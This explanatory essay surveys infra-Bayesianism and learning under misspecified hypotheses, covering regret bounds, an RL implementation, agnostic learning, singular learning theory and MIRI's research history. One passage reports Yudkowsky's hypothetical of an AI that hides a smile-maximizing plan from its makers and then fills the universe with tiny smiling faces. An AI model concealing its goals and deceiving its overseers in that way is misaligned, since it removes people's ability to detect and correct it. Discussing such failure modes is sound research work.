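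A Bayesian can sometimes learn a partial regularity without credal sets. Matolcsi's *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* cites a 2011 result by Tor Lattimore, Marcus Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane that if the even bits of a sequence are always the same, a version of Solomonoff induction becomes nearly certain of them, even if the odd bits follow no computable pattern. In 2023 Matolcsi listed as an open question whether this also works when the even bits are random with a fixed bias. However, Solomonoff induction is uncomputable, and Kosoy's argument is about agents with limited computing power. Such agents' precise hypotheses are all easy to compute, so if they are Bayesian, they are wrongly certain that the whole world is easy to compute too.

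### Updating without abandoning the plan

Maximin causes trouble when the agent learns something. Suppose an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown mix, and someone draws one ball. If it is yellow, the agent wins 1. If not, the agent learns only that the ball is not yellow, then bets on red or black and wins 1 if the bet is correct. Let q be the probability of drawing a black ball, which can be anything from 0 to 2/3.

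Before the draw, a plan to bet on black wins with probability 2/3 whatever q is, because it wins if the ball is black or yellow. A plan to bet on red wins with probability 1 − q, which may be as low as 1/3, so the agent plans to bet on black. The agent then learns that the ball is not yellow. If it applies Bayes' rule to each distribution in the set, the probability of black may be as low as 0, while that of red is at least 1/3. Maximin now favors red, so the agent abandons its plan.

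Kosoy and Appel's rule avoids this. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, write it as

(m, c) → (m restricted to what the agent observed, c + the expected reward under m from everything else).

Here m is a probability distribution multiplied by a scale factor, and c is a constant called the offset, which starts at zero. In the urn example, each distribution keeps its weight of 1/3 on red and q on black. Their sum, 1/3 + q, is the probability of the observation. The offset becomes 2/3 − q, the reward that yellow would have brought. Betting on black is then worth q + (2/3 − q) = 2/3, and betting on red is worth 1/3 + (2/3 − q) = 1 − q, as before the draw.

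| Bet | Worst case before the draw | After Bayes' rule on each distribution | After the infra-Bayesian rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 2/3 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Red | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

In general the agent then rescales the whole set, which does not change how it ranks its options. When the set has only one member, the rule reduces to Bayes' rule. Gilboa and Schmeidler published an equivalent rule in 1993, stated in terms of preferences between actions.

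The rule keeps Tuesday's choices consistent with Monday's plan, but it makes the agent's choice depend on rewards in situations that the agent knows did not occur. For example, the agent would have bet on red if yellow had paid nothing.

### A bet against a predictor

Gelb's *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* uses a betting game to argue that Bayesians need infra-Bayesianism. The game has two yes-no questions, whose answers are independent and equally likely to be yes or no. A predictor called Omega, which knows the answers and can predict the player's bets, chooses which question to ask. The player can bet on an answer, winning $1.10 if right and losing $1.00 if wrong, or decline to bet.

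Bob is a Bayesian who assumes that Omega's choice of question doesn't depend on his bets. Whatever else he believes about Omega, he thinks one of the two answers has at least a 50% chance of being right, so he expects to gain at least 0.5 × 1.10 − 0.5 × 1.00 = $0.05. But Omega asks a question that Bob will get wrong whenever there is one. Bob wins only if he would have been right on both questions, so his actual expected gain is 0.25 × 1.10 − 0.75 × 1.00 = −$0.475.

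Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian, has a credal set that fixes the probabilities of the answers and leaves Omega's choice open. For any way of betting, the set contains a distribution on which she loses $0.475 on average, so she declines. (If she could toss a coin that Omega cannot foresee, she would be right half the time on either question, and should bet.)

Gelb says Bob will lose money unless he accepts an odd causal structure, in which his bets are connected with the question he gets. That structure is correct in this game, and a Bayesian can believe in it. Suppose Bob gives probability p to the hypothesis that Omega picks questions he will get wrong, and the rest to the hypothesis that Omega picks at random. He then expects 0.05 − 0.525p dollars per bet, so he declines once p exceeds about 9.5%. If p starts at 0.1% and the game repeats, each loss multiplies the odds of the first hypothesis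 by 1.5 and each win halves them. He will typically stop betting after about 36 rounds.

The example therefore counts against Bob's assumption, not against Bayes' rule. Bob needs only the rough idea that he tends to be wrong about the question he gets, not a detailed model of Omega. Ingrid's advantage is that she is safe without that idea. But she gives up five cents a round if Omega chooses at random, unless her hypotheses also include random choice and she gives it enough weight.

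Credal sets also let an agent reason about predictors without the shared device that reflective oracles require. In Newcomb's problem, a player can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and an open box containing a small sum. The closed box holds a large sum only if a predictor expected the player to take it alone. In the AXRP interview, Kosoy describes a hypothesis that lets the predictor predict anything but gives infinite reward if a prediction is false. In the worst case, the prediction is therefore always correct, so the agent takes only the closed box.

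This approach fails in a variant where both boxes are transparent and the prediction is about what the player would do on seeing the large sum. If the predictor leaves that box empty, the player never sees the large sum, so the prediction is never tested. Aryal and colleagues ran the standard problem with prizes of 10 and 1, and their agent correctly took one box when the predictor was more than 55% accurate. But they had given the agent the prizes and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn.

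### What the regret bounds promise

The main theorems concern agents that do have to learn. In one of Kosoy's examples, a city sets its traffic lights each day. Two roads lead out of a residential area, one to the beach and one to the cinema, and a third road crosses both. The expected traffic on the third road and the expected total number of trips to the beach and cinema are fixed but unknown. The split between beach and cinema trips may change from day to day in any way, even in response to the lights. Each hypothesis therefore specifies the two expected values and leaves the split open.

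Kosoy's algorithm keeps a set of hypotheses that fit the data, picks the one with the highest maximin reward, and repeats that hypothesis's best action until the results narrow the set substantially. It is therefore optimistic about which hypothesis is true, but assumes the worst about whatever that hypothesis leaves open. After N rounds, its total regret is at most proportional to √N, apart from logarithmic factors, so the bound on average regret per round roughly halves when the number of rounds quadruples.

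Regret here has a weaker meaning than usual. The comparison is with the reward that the best fixed action would guarantee under the true hypothesis, and not with what that action would actually have earned. The theorem also needs several assumptions:

- A credal set may constrain only the average outcome, and only through linear equations.
- The reward must be a convex function of the outcome and must not change too steeply.
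- A finite number of parameters must describe the hypotheses, in a linear way.

The restriction to equations matters because Kosoy shows that with inequalities, such as "this average is at least 0.4", regret can grow almost in proportion to N when there are many dimensions.

*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) extends the theory to a much wider range of problems, including tasks that an agent repeats in episodes. With S states, A actions, H steps per episode and T episodes, regret is at most about H√(S³AT), again ignoring logarithmic factors. The previous bound grew as T^(2/3), so the new one is better when there are many episodes. The algorithm estimates what will happen by running a kind of prediction market among the hypotheses, an idea related to logical induction. It is not computationally efficient, and the paper leaves open whether an efficient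 algorithm could achieve a similar bound.

They also answer the charge of pessimism more precisely. Several hypotheses can be true at once, since one may be more detailed than another. If one true hypothesis guarantees an average reward of 0.4 and another guarantees 0.7, an agent with low regret on both will eventually get about 0.7 or more, whether or not the environment is hostile. But if some pattern that none of the hypotheses describe would let the agent earn 0.9, the bound doesn't guarantee that the agent will discover it.

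These results weaken the realizability assumption but still require at least one hypothesis in the class to be true. Including the hypothesis that anything may happen easily meets this requirement, but it guarantees only the worst possible reward. The theorem's value for a given agent depends on how much the agent's best true hypothesis rules out.

The bounds also don't deal with traps, because they assume that every round or episode offers the same opportunities as the last, so no mistake is permanent. Matolcsi reports a more general theorem by Kosoy for worlds with hidden states, but it requires that the agent can always get from any state to any other, whatever the environment does, which rules out death, for example. Matolcsi notes that neither classical nor infra-Bayesian theory has a good account of how to act when traps are possible.

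### A first implementation

Aryal and colleagues built what they describe as the first working infra-Bayesian agent that learns from rewards. When they gave it a single distribution instead of a larger set, it behaved exactly like a Bayesian agent, as it should.

Their first comparison under Knightian uncertainty provides little evidence about learning. One option pays off with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, the other with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and both probabilities can change at every step. The infra-Bayesian agent always picks the second option, which guarantees at least a 0.4 probability of a payoff. The Bayesian agents were each certain of one extreme case, and some made worse choices. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian with a uniform prior would have made the same choice as their agent.

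A second experiment does involve learning. One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, but the agent doesn't know which is which. In risky worlds, the 0.7 arm also sometimes gives a penalty of 1000, with a 1% chance per pull, judging by the reported regrets. The infra-Bayesian agent assigned probabilities to which arm was which, but not to whether the world was risky. The results below cover 100 pulls by agents that always chose the arm that currently looked best.

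| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 99% on risky | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 1% on risky | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 1% on risky | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent did far better than the Bayesian agent with the wrong prior, but no better than the one with the right prior. The wrong prior also had to be very wrong to produce this gap. Once a Bayesian agent knows which arm gives a reward more often, it expects 0.7 − 10r from that arm, where r is the probability it assigns to a risky world. It will prefer the other arm, which has an expected reward of 0.3, whenever r is above 4%.

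In mostly safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent's caution led to high regret. Its median regret of 39.6, at 0.4 per pull of the worse arm, means that it chose that arm 99 times out of 100. It so rarely tried the better arm that it had little chance to discover that the arm was safe. Kosoy's algorithm explores by being optimistic about which hypothesis is true, but this agent did not explore this way, so the experiment does not test the algorithm behind the regret bounds.

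The experiment doesn't test strict non-realizability either. The Bayesian that did badly had a grain of truth, since it gave the risky worlds a prior probability of 1%, and it failed because its prior was bad. The arm on which the agent can lose 1000 isn't strictly a trap either, since the agent can keep playing after the loss.

### When no hypothesis says enough

Matolcsi's example of an agent with a hidden flaw is a harder test. The agent should always play X, but it plays the high-loss action Y while the observations follow a certain pattern. Matolcsi asks whether low regret on infra-Bayesian hypotheses would rule out such a flaw.

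Suppose an agent loses 1 point each time it plays Y and 2 points each time it observes a 1. Suppose also that it has a flaw: the pattern 0, 1, 0, 1 makes it play Y. Consider first the hypothesis that anything may happen. A hostile environment can make the agent lose 2 points per turn by showing only 1s. If it shows the pattern instead, the agent loses an average of 1 point per turn from the observations and 1 from playing Y, which is the same total. The environment gains nothing by exploiting the flaw, so an agent with low regret may still have it.

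A more informative hypothesis can rule a flaw out. Suppose the trigger is now the sequence with a 1 at every square-free position. Even if no hypothesis describes the whole sequence, one may require a 0 at every position divisible by 4 or 9. That leaves about 67% of positions unconstrained, and the agent loses about 1.33 per turn if all of them hold 1s. The square-free sequence has 1s at about 61% of positions, so the agent loses 1.22 per turn from the observations and another 1 from playing Y. The flaw raises the worst-case loss from about 1.33 to about 2.22 per turn, so an agent with low regret on this hypothesis cannot have it.

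This improves on the classical theory because the hypothesis that protects the agent needs to describe only part of the sequence, though it still has to describe enough of it. Matolcsi imagines an agent that has learned that a hot stove burns its hand and expects the worst from everything it can't explain. If it then has a run of good luck that none of its hypotheses accounts for, the regret bound no longer guarantees that it will avoid touching the stove.

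One possible repair is a hypothesis that limits the average harm from everything unrelated to the stove. Matolcsi objects that the hypothesis would need a time frame for the average. Good and bad runs of growing length, like the coin flips in runs of doubling length, would eventually break the limit over any fixed time frame. If the time frame were the agent's whole life, the agent might have to spend much of its life testing the hypothesis.

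Kosoy replied under the post that an agent has to explore, and that a sensible algorithm would touch the stove only if some plausible hypothesis made this worthwhile. But Kosoy conceded that the regret bound alone does not rule out touching it without such a reason. Kosoy then proposed a stricter standard, convergence to an especially robust policy for the true hypothesis. This did not work, because two hypotheses can both be true, one more detailed than the other, and there may be no single policy that is optimal for both.

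In 2023 Matolcsi judged the general guarantees "pretty weak", though better than the classical ones, and doubted that a class of hypotheses could be detailed enough to be useful and still fit in a realistic agent. The later regret bounds are sharper, but they assume that the class contains a useful true hypothesis, so they don't answer this doubt. Kosoy considers it natural to assume that a prior can be both rich and practical to compute with. Kosoy's evidence is that simple deep-learning algorithms work well across many domains, and such a prior is probably the mathematical explanation.

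## Are standard statistics and machine learning enough for the AI systems being built?

Many machine-learning theorists see less need than Kosoy does for a rich prior, because their guarantees have never required a true hypothesis.

### Competing with the best in the class

In *agnostic learning*, the learner tries to do almost as well as the best member of a class, however bad that member is. Suppose a company has 1,000 candidate spam filters and 10,000 labelled emails, all drawn independently from the same source as future emails. It picks the filter that makes the fewest mistakes on them. By a standard inequality, we can be 95% confident that none of the 1,000 observed error rates is off by more than

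√(ln(2 × 1,000 / 0.05) / (2 × 10,000)) ≈ 2.3 percentage points.

The chosen filter may look up to 2.3 percentage points better than it is, and the best filter up to 2.3 points worse, so the chosen filter is at most about 4.6 points worse than the best. If the best filter misclassifies 30% of emails, the chosen one misclassifies at most about 34.6%.

A true hypothesis would speed this up. If one of the filters never made a mistake, the same emails would be enough to find a filter with an error rate below about 0.1%. But for yes-or-no classification, the only benefit of realizability is faster learning. *A Theory of Universal Agnostic Learning* (Hanneke and Moran, 2026) sorts infinite classes by how fast the excess error can shrink as the number of examples n grows. For some classes, the best rate is 1/n with realizability and only slightly better than 1/√n without it. The classes for which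 learning can be arbitrarily slow are the same in both cases.

These results assume independent examples and a world that stays the same when the learner is tested. Rakhlin and Sridharan (2012), in *Statistical Learning Theory and Sequential Prediction*, call both assumptions rather strong, and *online learning* drops them. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, gives an example in *A Fervent Defense of Frequentist Statistics*, in which a bettor sees other people's bets before each horse race. The bettor gives everyone equal weight at first, follows one person chosen at random in proportion to the weights, and after each race cuts the weights of those who lost money. If the loss per race is between 0 and 1, then whatever the race results, the bettor's average loss after T races exceeds that of the best of N people by at most √(ln N / (2T)). With a billion people and 10,000 races,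 that is about 0.03 per race.

Steinhardt extends the method from people to all computer programs, which gives a rival to Solomonoff induction for many measures of error. Under log loss, the rule for cutting weights is Bayes' rule, so the dispute is partly about how to justify an algorithm that both sides might use. In Steinhardt's account, a Bayesian assumes that the data came from the prior and concludes that no other method does better. An online learner assumes only that someone in the pool bets well, and concludes that its own bets will do nearly as well. Steinhardt thinks that the Bayesian's assumption very rarely holds, and that Bayesian methods must therefore owe their practical success to some other, unstated assumption.

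Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, objected in the comments with the example of an AI that learns to maximize smiles. At first it makes people happy. Once it is clever enough, it fills the universe with tiny smiling faces, a plan it had hidden from its makers. No record of its earlier behavior would have revealed that it was pursuing smiles rather than happiness.

Steinhardt replied that one could give the AI an extra action, asking its programmers, which would lose a small fixed amount of reward and be worth taking whenever the AI is seriously unsure. Steinhardt also doubted that a really intelligent agent would fail in this way, but conceded a more general difficulty. For any program that describes how actions lead to rewards, a slightly longer one fits all the data so far equally well but assigns an enormous penalty to the next action. A Bayesian gives the longer program a low prior,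 which in Steinhardt's view hides the need for an assumption instead of removing it.

### When actions change the data

An agent's choices usually affect what happens next, whereas the bettor's choices do not affect the horses. Suppose a player chooses X or Y in each round. If they choose X in the first round, they lose 1 in every later round whatever they do, but if they choose Y first, they lose nothing. A player who starts with X has zero regret by the usual definition, because switching to Y in any later round would not have helped.

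Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, use this example to argue for a different measure, *policy regret*. It compares the player's loss with what they would have lost by following another policy from the start, given how the environment would have responded to that policy. The player who opened with X has a policy regret of 1 per round. Every player must open with something, and some environment punishes that opening forever. Because of such traps, no algorithm can guarantee that its average policy regret will shrink to zero.

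Regret, the usual measure, can even favor bad behavior. An algorithm can keep its regret low by repeating an action that makes every option equally bad in the next round, because the alternatives then look no better than its own choice. Arora and colleagues describe this as learning "how to make its competitors look bad".

A guarantee is possible if the environment responds only to the last few actions. The player can then repeat each action for a block of rounds and treat the block as a single round, because most of the block shows the effects of that action alone. With a fixed number of available actions, total policy regret over T rounds grows no faster than about T^(2/3).

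Arora (2026), in *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games*, obtains a rate of about √T in a more complicated setting, where the player sees only part of the situation and the opponent adapts to the player's recent policies. This result about acting is stronger, but its proof again assumes realizability, meaning that the player's class of models contains the true game and the opponent's true way of responding. The proof also requires the opponent's memory to be limited or to fade quickly.

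### Learning to act without the right policy

*Reinforcement learning* trains an agent by trial and error, using rewards. In *When is Agnostic Reinforcement Learning Statistically Tractable?*, Jia, Li and colleagues (2023) ask how many attempts an agent needs to find a policy almost as good as the best in a given class. They do not assume that the class contains the best possible policy or that the agent has a correct model of the environment, because they think realizability rarely holds in practice.

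Learning to act is much harder than choosing a spam filter. The company can test all 1,000 filters on one labelled email, because it can check what each would have answered. One attempt at a task tests only the policies that would have taken the same actions. Suppose a task has 50 steps with two possible actions at each, and only one of the 2⁵⁰ sequences earns a reward. The agent has to try the sequences one by one, which could take about 10¹⁵ attempts. In the worst case, the number of attempts needed to learn to act grows with the number of policies, while the number of labelled examples needed to learn to classify grows with the natural logarithm of the number of classifiers (about 35 for 2⁵⁰ classifiers).

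Some classes of policies are easier to learn. Jia and colleagues define the *spanning capacity* of a class as the largest number of state-action pairs that its policies can reach at any one step in any deterministic environment. If the agent can use a simulator to try any action in any state, it needs a number of trials roughly proportional to this capacity. A small capacity is not enough if the agent has to start every attempt from the beginning. For this setting, they construct a class where the number of attempts needed grows faster than any polynomial in the capacity and the length of the task.

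Learning can be hard even when the class contains the best policy, because the agent still has to search for it, as in the 50-step example. In *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, Krishnamurthy, Li and Sekhari (2025) prove that learning can remain infeasible in this situation even if the agent can return to any state it has already visited.

*The Sample Complexity of Policy Learning with Mu-Resets* (Li, 2026) examines how much realizability helps when the agent can also begin attempts from a given distribution of states. The benefit depends on how well that distribution covers the environment. Under one standard coverage condition, realizability does not help, and the number of attempts needed can grow exponentially with the number of steps H. Under a stricter coverage condition, realizability reduces the growth from exponential in H to exponential in √H. This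 is a big improvement but not a practical guarantee. With two actions, 100 steps and a coverage constant of 2, the main factor in the bound is still 4²⁰, or about a trillion.

Non-realizability is more harmful when the agent learns from an expert. According to *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025), expert feedback removes the dependence on spanning capacity if the expert's policy is in the agent's class. If it isn't, the feedback may not help at all, even when another policy in the class performs as well as the expert. Human annotators' policies are unlikely to be exactly in the class.

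Krishnamurthy and colleagues also show that learning is feasible if the agent can both return to earlier states and start from a suitable spread of new ones, provided that a small number of hidden states generate everything it sees. Developers can often restart a programming task in this way during training, but they can't restart the world after deploying an agent. Since developers do train language models successfully with reinforcement learning, their tasks must be far easier than the worst case, though the agnostic bounds do little to explain why.

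### Singular learning theory

Sumio Watanabe's *singular learning theory* studies Bayesian learning in models that, like neural networks, can make the same predictions with many different parameter settings. For example, suppose we predict y as a·b·x when y does not depend on x. Every setting with a = 0 or b = 0 is then correct, so the model is effectively simpler than its two parameters suggest.

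When a Bayesian compares models, or regions of one network's parameter space, the posterior favors the one with the lowest *free energy*. With n examples this is roughly

nL + λ log n,

where L is the loss per example at the best setting and λ, the *learning coefficient*, measures effective complexity. (The full formula in *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities* (2026) also has a log log n term and a random term that stays bounded.) The λ log n term arises because only settings within about 1/n of the lowest loss still matter after n examples, and their share of the prior shrinks roughly as n^(−λ). An ordinary model with d parameters has λ = d/2. In the a·b·x example λ is 1/2, not 1.

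| Model | Free energy at n = 1,000 | Free energy at n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| L = 0.50, λ = 10 | 569 | 5,092 |
| L = 0.49, λ = 20 | 628 | 5,084 |

The simpler model does better with 1,000 examples and the more accurate one does better with 10,000, with the switch at about 9,100. This comparison doesn't require either model to be true.

For false models, the formula needs an extra condition. The gap in log loss between a setting and the best one must have an average square that is at most a constant times its average, so that random fluctuations die away as settings approach the best. Watanabe's *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* (2012) explains that this condition holds if the model contains the truth. It also holds if the model is regular, with a single best setting around which the loss curves upwards in every direction. If the model is both false and singular, the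 condition may or may not hold, according to *Asymptotic Learning Curve and Renormalizable Condition in Statistical Learning Theory* (2010). Without it, the free energy takes a different form, as *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework between Statistical Mechanics* (2024) notes.

Suppose a coin is fair, but the model allows only a 40% or a 60% chance of heads, which are equally far from the truth. After 10,000 tosses, chance typically makes their total losses differ by about 40, whereas increasing λ by 1 adds only about 9 to the free energy. Chance can therefore outweigh a real difference in complexity. A large network trained on human text is probably both singular and misspecified, so nobody can assume the condition holds in the case that matters most here.

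The formula describes a Bayesian posterior, but developers train networks by gradient descent, which follows one path through the parameter space and may not end where the posterior concentrates. Daniel Murfet and colleagues are trying to connect the two. In a 2023 study of a very small network, they found that Bayesian learning and gradient descent both moved from simple, inaccurate configurations to complex, accurate ones, and that the same configurations mattered in each. This makes the connection plausible, but large language models may behave differently.

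### Do language models update as Bayesians?

A language model can also learn from the text in its prompt, without any change to its parameters. Gupta, Corona and colleagues tested this in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025) by showing models a series of flips from a biased coin and comparing the models' probability of heads with the one given by Bayes' rule. The models began with poor priors, often even when the prompt stated the bias. As the flips accumulated, their probabilities broadly followed Bayes' rule, and most of the remaining error came from the priors rather than the updating.

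Language models did worse on a less artificial task. In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), Linlu Qiu and colleagues had models guess which of three flights a simulated user would prefer in each of five rounds, and told them the answer after each guess. A program using Bayes' rule reached about 81% accuracy, against 33% for guessing at random, while the language models typically improved little after the first round. Training them to imitate the Bayesian program's guesses, including its early mistakes, worked better than training them on the correct answers. The improvement carried over to hotels and online shopping.

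These models are far behind those of late 2026, so the scores are weak evidence about current systems. The experiments also leave non-realizability largely untested, because the coin had a fixed bias and the simulated user's preferences were among those the Bayesian program considered. Testing it would require a pattern outside the comparison program's hypotheses, such as the coin flips that come in runs of doubling length.

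### Does the theory bear on current systems?

Some alignment researchers, who work on making AI systems do what people intend, doubt that formal learning theory will help with language-model agents. One complaint is that the theory does not explain why neural networks generalise. A network that can learn to read handwritten digits can also memorise the same images with random labels, which teaches it nothing useful about new images. An explanation of generalisation therefore needs some assumption about the real world, and theorists seldom make one.

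Defenders of infra-Bayesianism reply that it does make such an assumption, namely that simple, partial descriptions of the world are often accurate enough to act on. This might help explain why people and networks can learn without simulating everything in detail. The assumption is reasonable, but nobody has yet derived the performance of an actual network from it.

It is also unclear how much of infra-Bayesian theory would apply to a practical system. An infra-Bayesian system that could compete with language models might only be a change in how developers fine-tune them, to make them more cautious in unfamiliar situations. Few of the theorems would apply to such a system, least of all those that assume there are no traps.

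Kosoy replied in a 2025 online exchange that making language-model agents safer is probably not a workable route to aligned AI. In Kosoy's view, researchers need a theory of agents before they can be confident about which approaches are promising. The theory need not be complete, just as complexity theory is useful to computer scientists even though they have not proved some of its main conjectures.

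Kosoy also thought it more likely than not that more than 15 years remained before dangerous systems arrived, and agreed that no method was likely to reduce the danger much within two years. The argument depends heavily on the 15-year estimate. Someone who expects dangerous systems sooner could accept everything Kosoy says about the value of a theory and still work on the language models that companies are building now.

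### From MIRI's agenda to its successors

MIRI's 2014 technical agenda, by Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein, listed realistic world-models, decision theory and reasoning under logical uncertainty among its main problems. In 2016 the grantmaker Open Philanthropy collected reviews of three papers from this programme. One of the papers was about letting a proof system reason about itself, so it is more relevant to agents that model themselves than to false hypotheses in general.

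In Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), the external reviewer of that paper called it an important milestone and guessed that only about 20 people in the world were equipped to start such a project. Two internal reviewers were also impressed by the work but doubted it mattered for safety. One expected future systems to be trained to reason well and considered their reliability "ultimately an empirical question", but saw room for legitimate disagreement. The other expected agents to reason by heuristics and to use logic only where it helped.

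The reviewers were largely right about how developers would build AI. This weakens the case for studying agents that trust themselves by proving theorems. It has less effect on the case for studying non-realizability, because a trained network is also much smaller than the world it acts in.

In January 2024 MIRI announced that it would prioritize policy and public communication over research because it thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time. That June it reported in its newsletter that the agent foundations team, including Garrabrant, was leaving to work independently. MIRI explained that Soares and Yudkowsky, who had sponsored the team, had become increasingly pessimistic about getting significant results soon enough because AI was advancing so quickly. It also praised the team's work and called the problem one of the most crucial that humanity faces. MIRI's stated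 reason was a lack of time, not a conclusion that the problem was unreal or that standard machine learning had solved it.

Kosoy and Appel continue the work at the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL). In an undated funding request, Kosoy, in *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, lists three main topics:

- how learners can exploit the fact that real-world patterns are built from simpler parts, which might explain the success of deep learning;
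- agents that reason about their own thinking, including how to deal with traps and uncertainty about logic;
- groups of agents, where infra-Bayesianism might avoid the need for a grain of truth.

The group had spent about $400,000 in the preceding year. The money came from several sources, including the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency and MIRI, which paid its grant directly to Kosoy. The request for a year's funding to hire a third researcher raised nothing.
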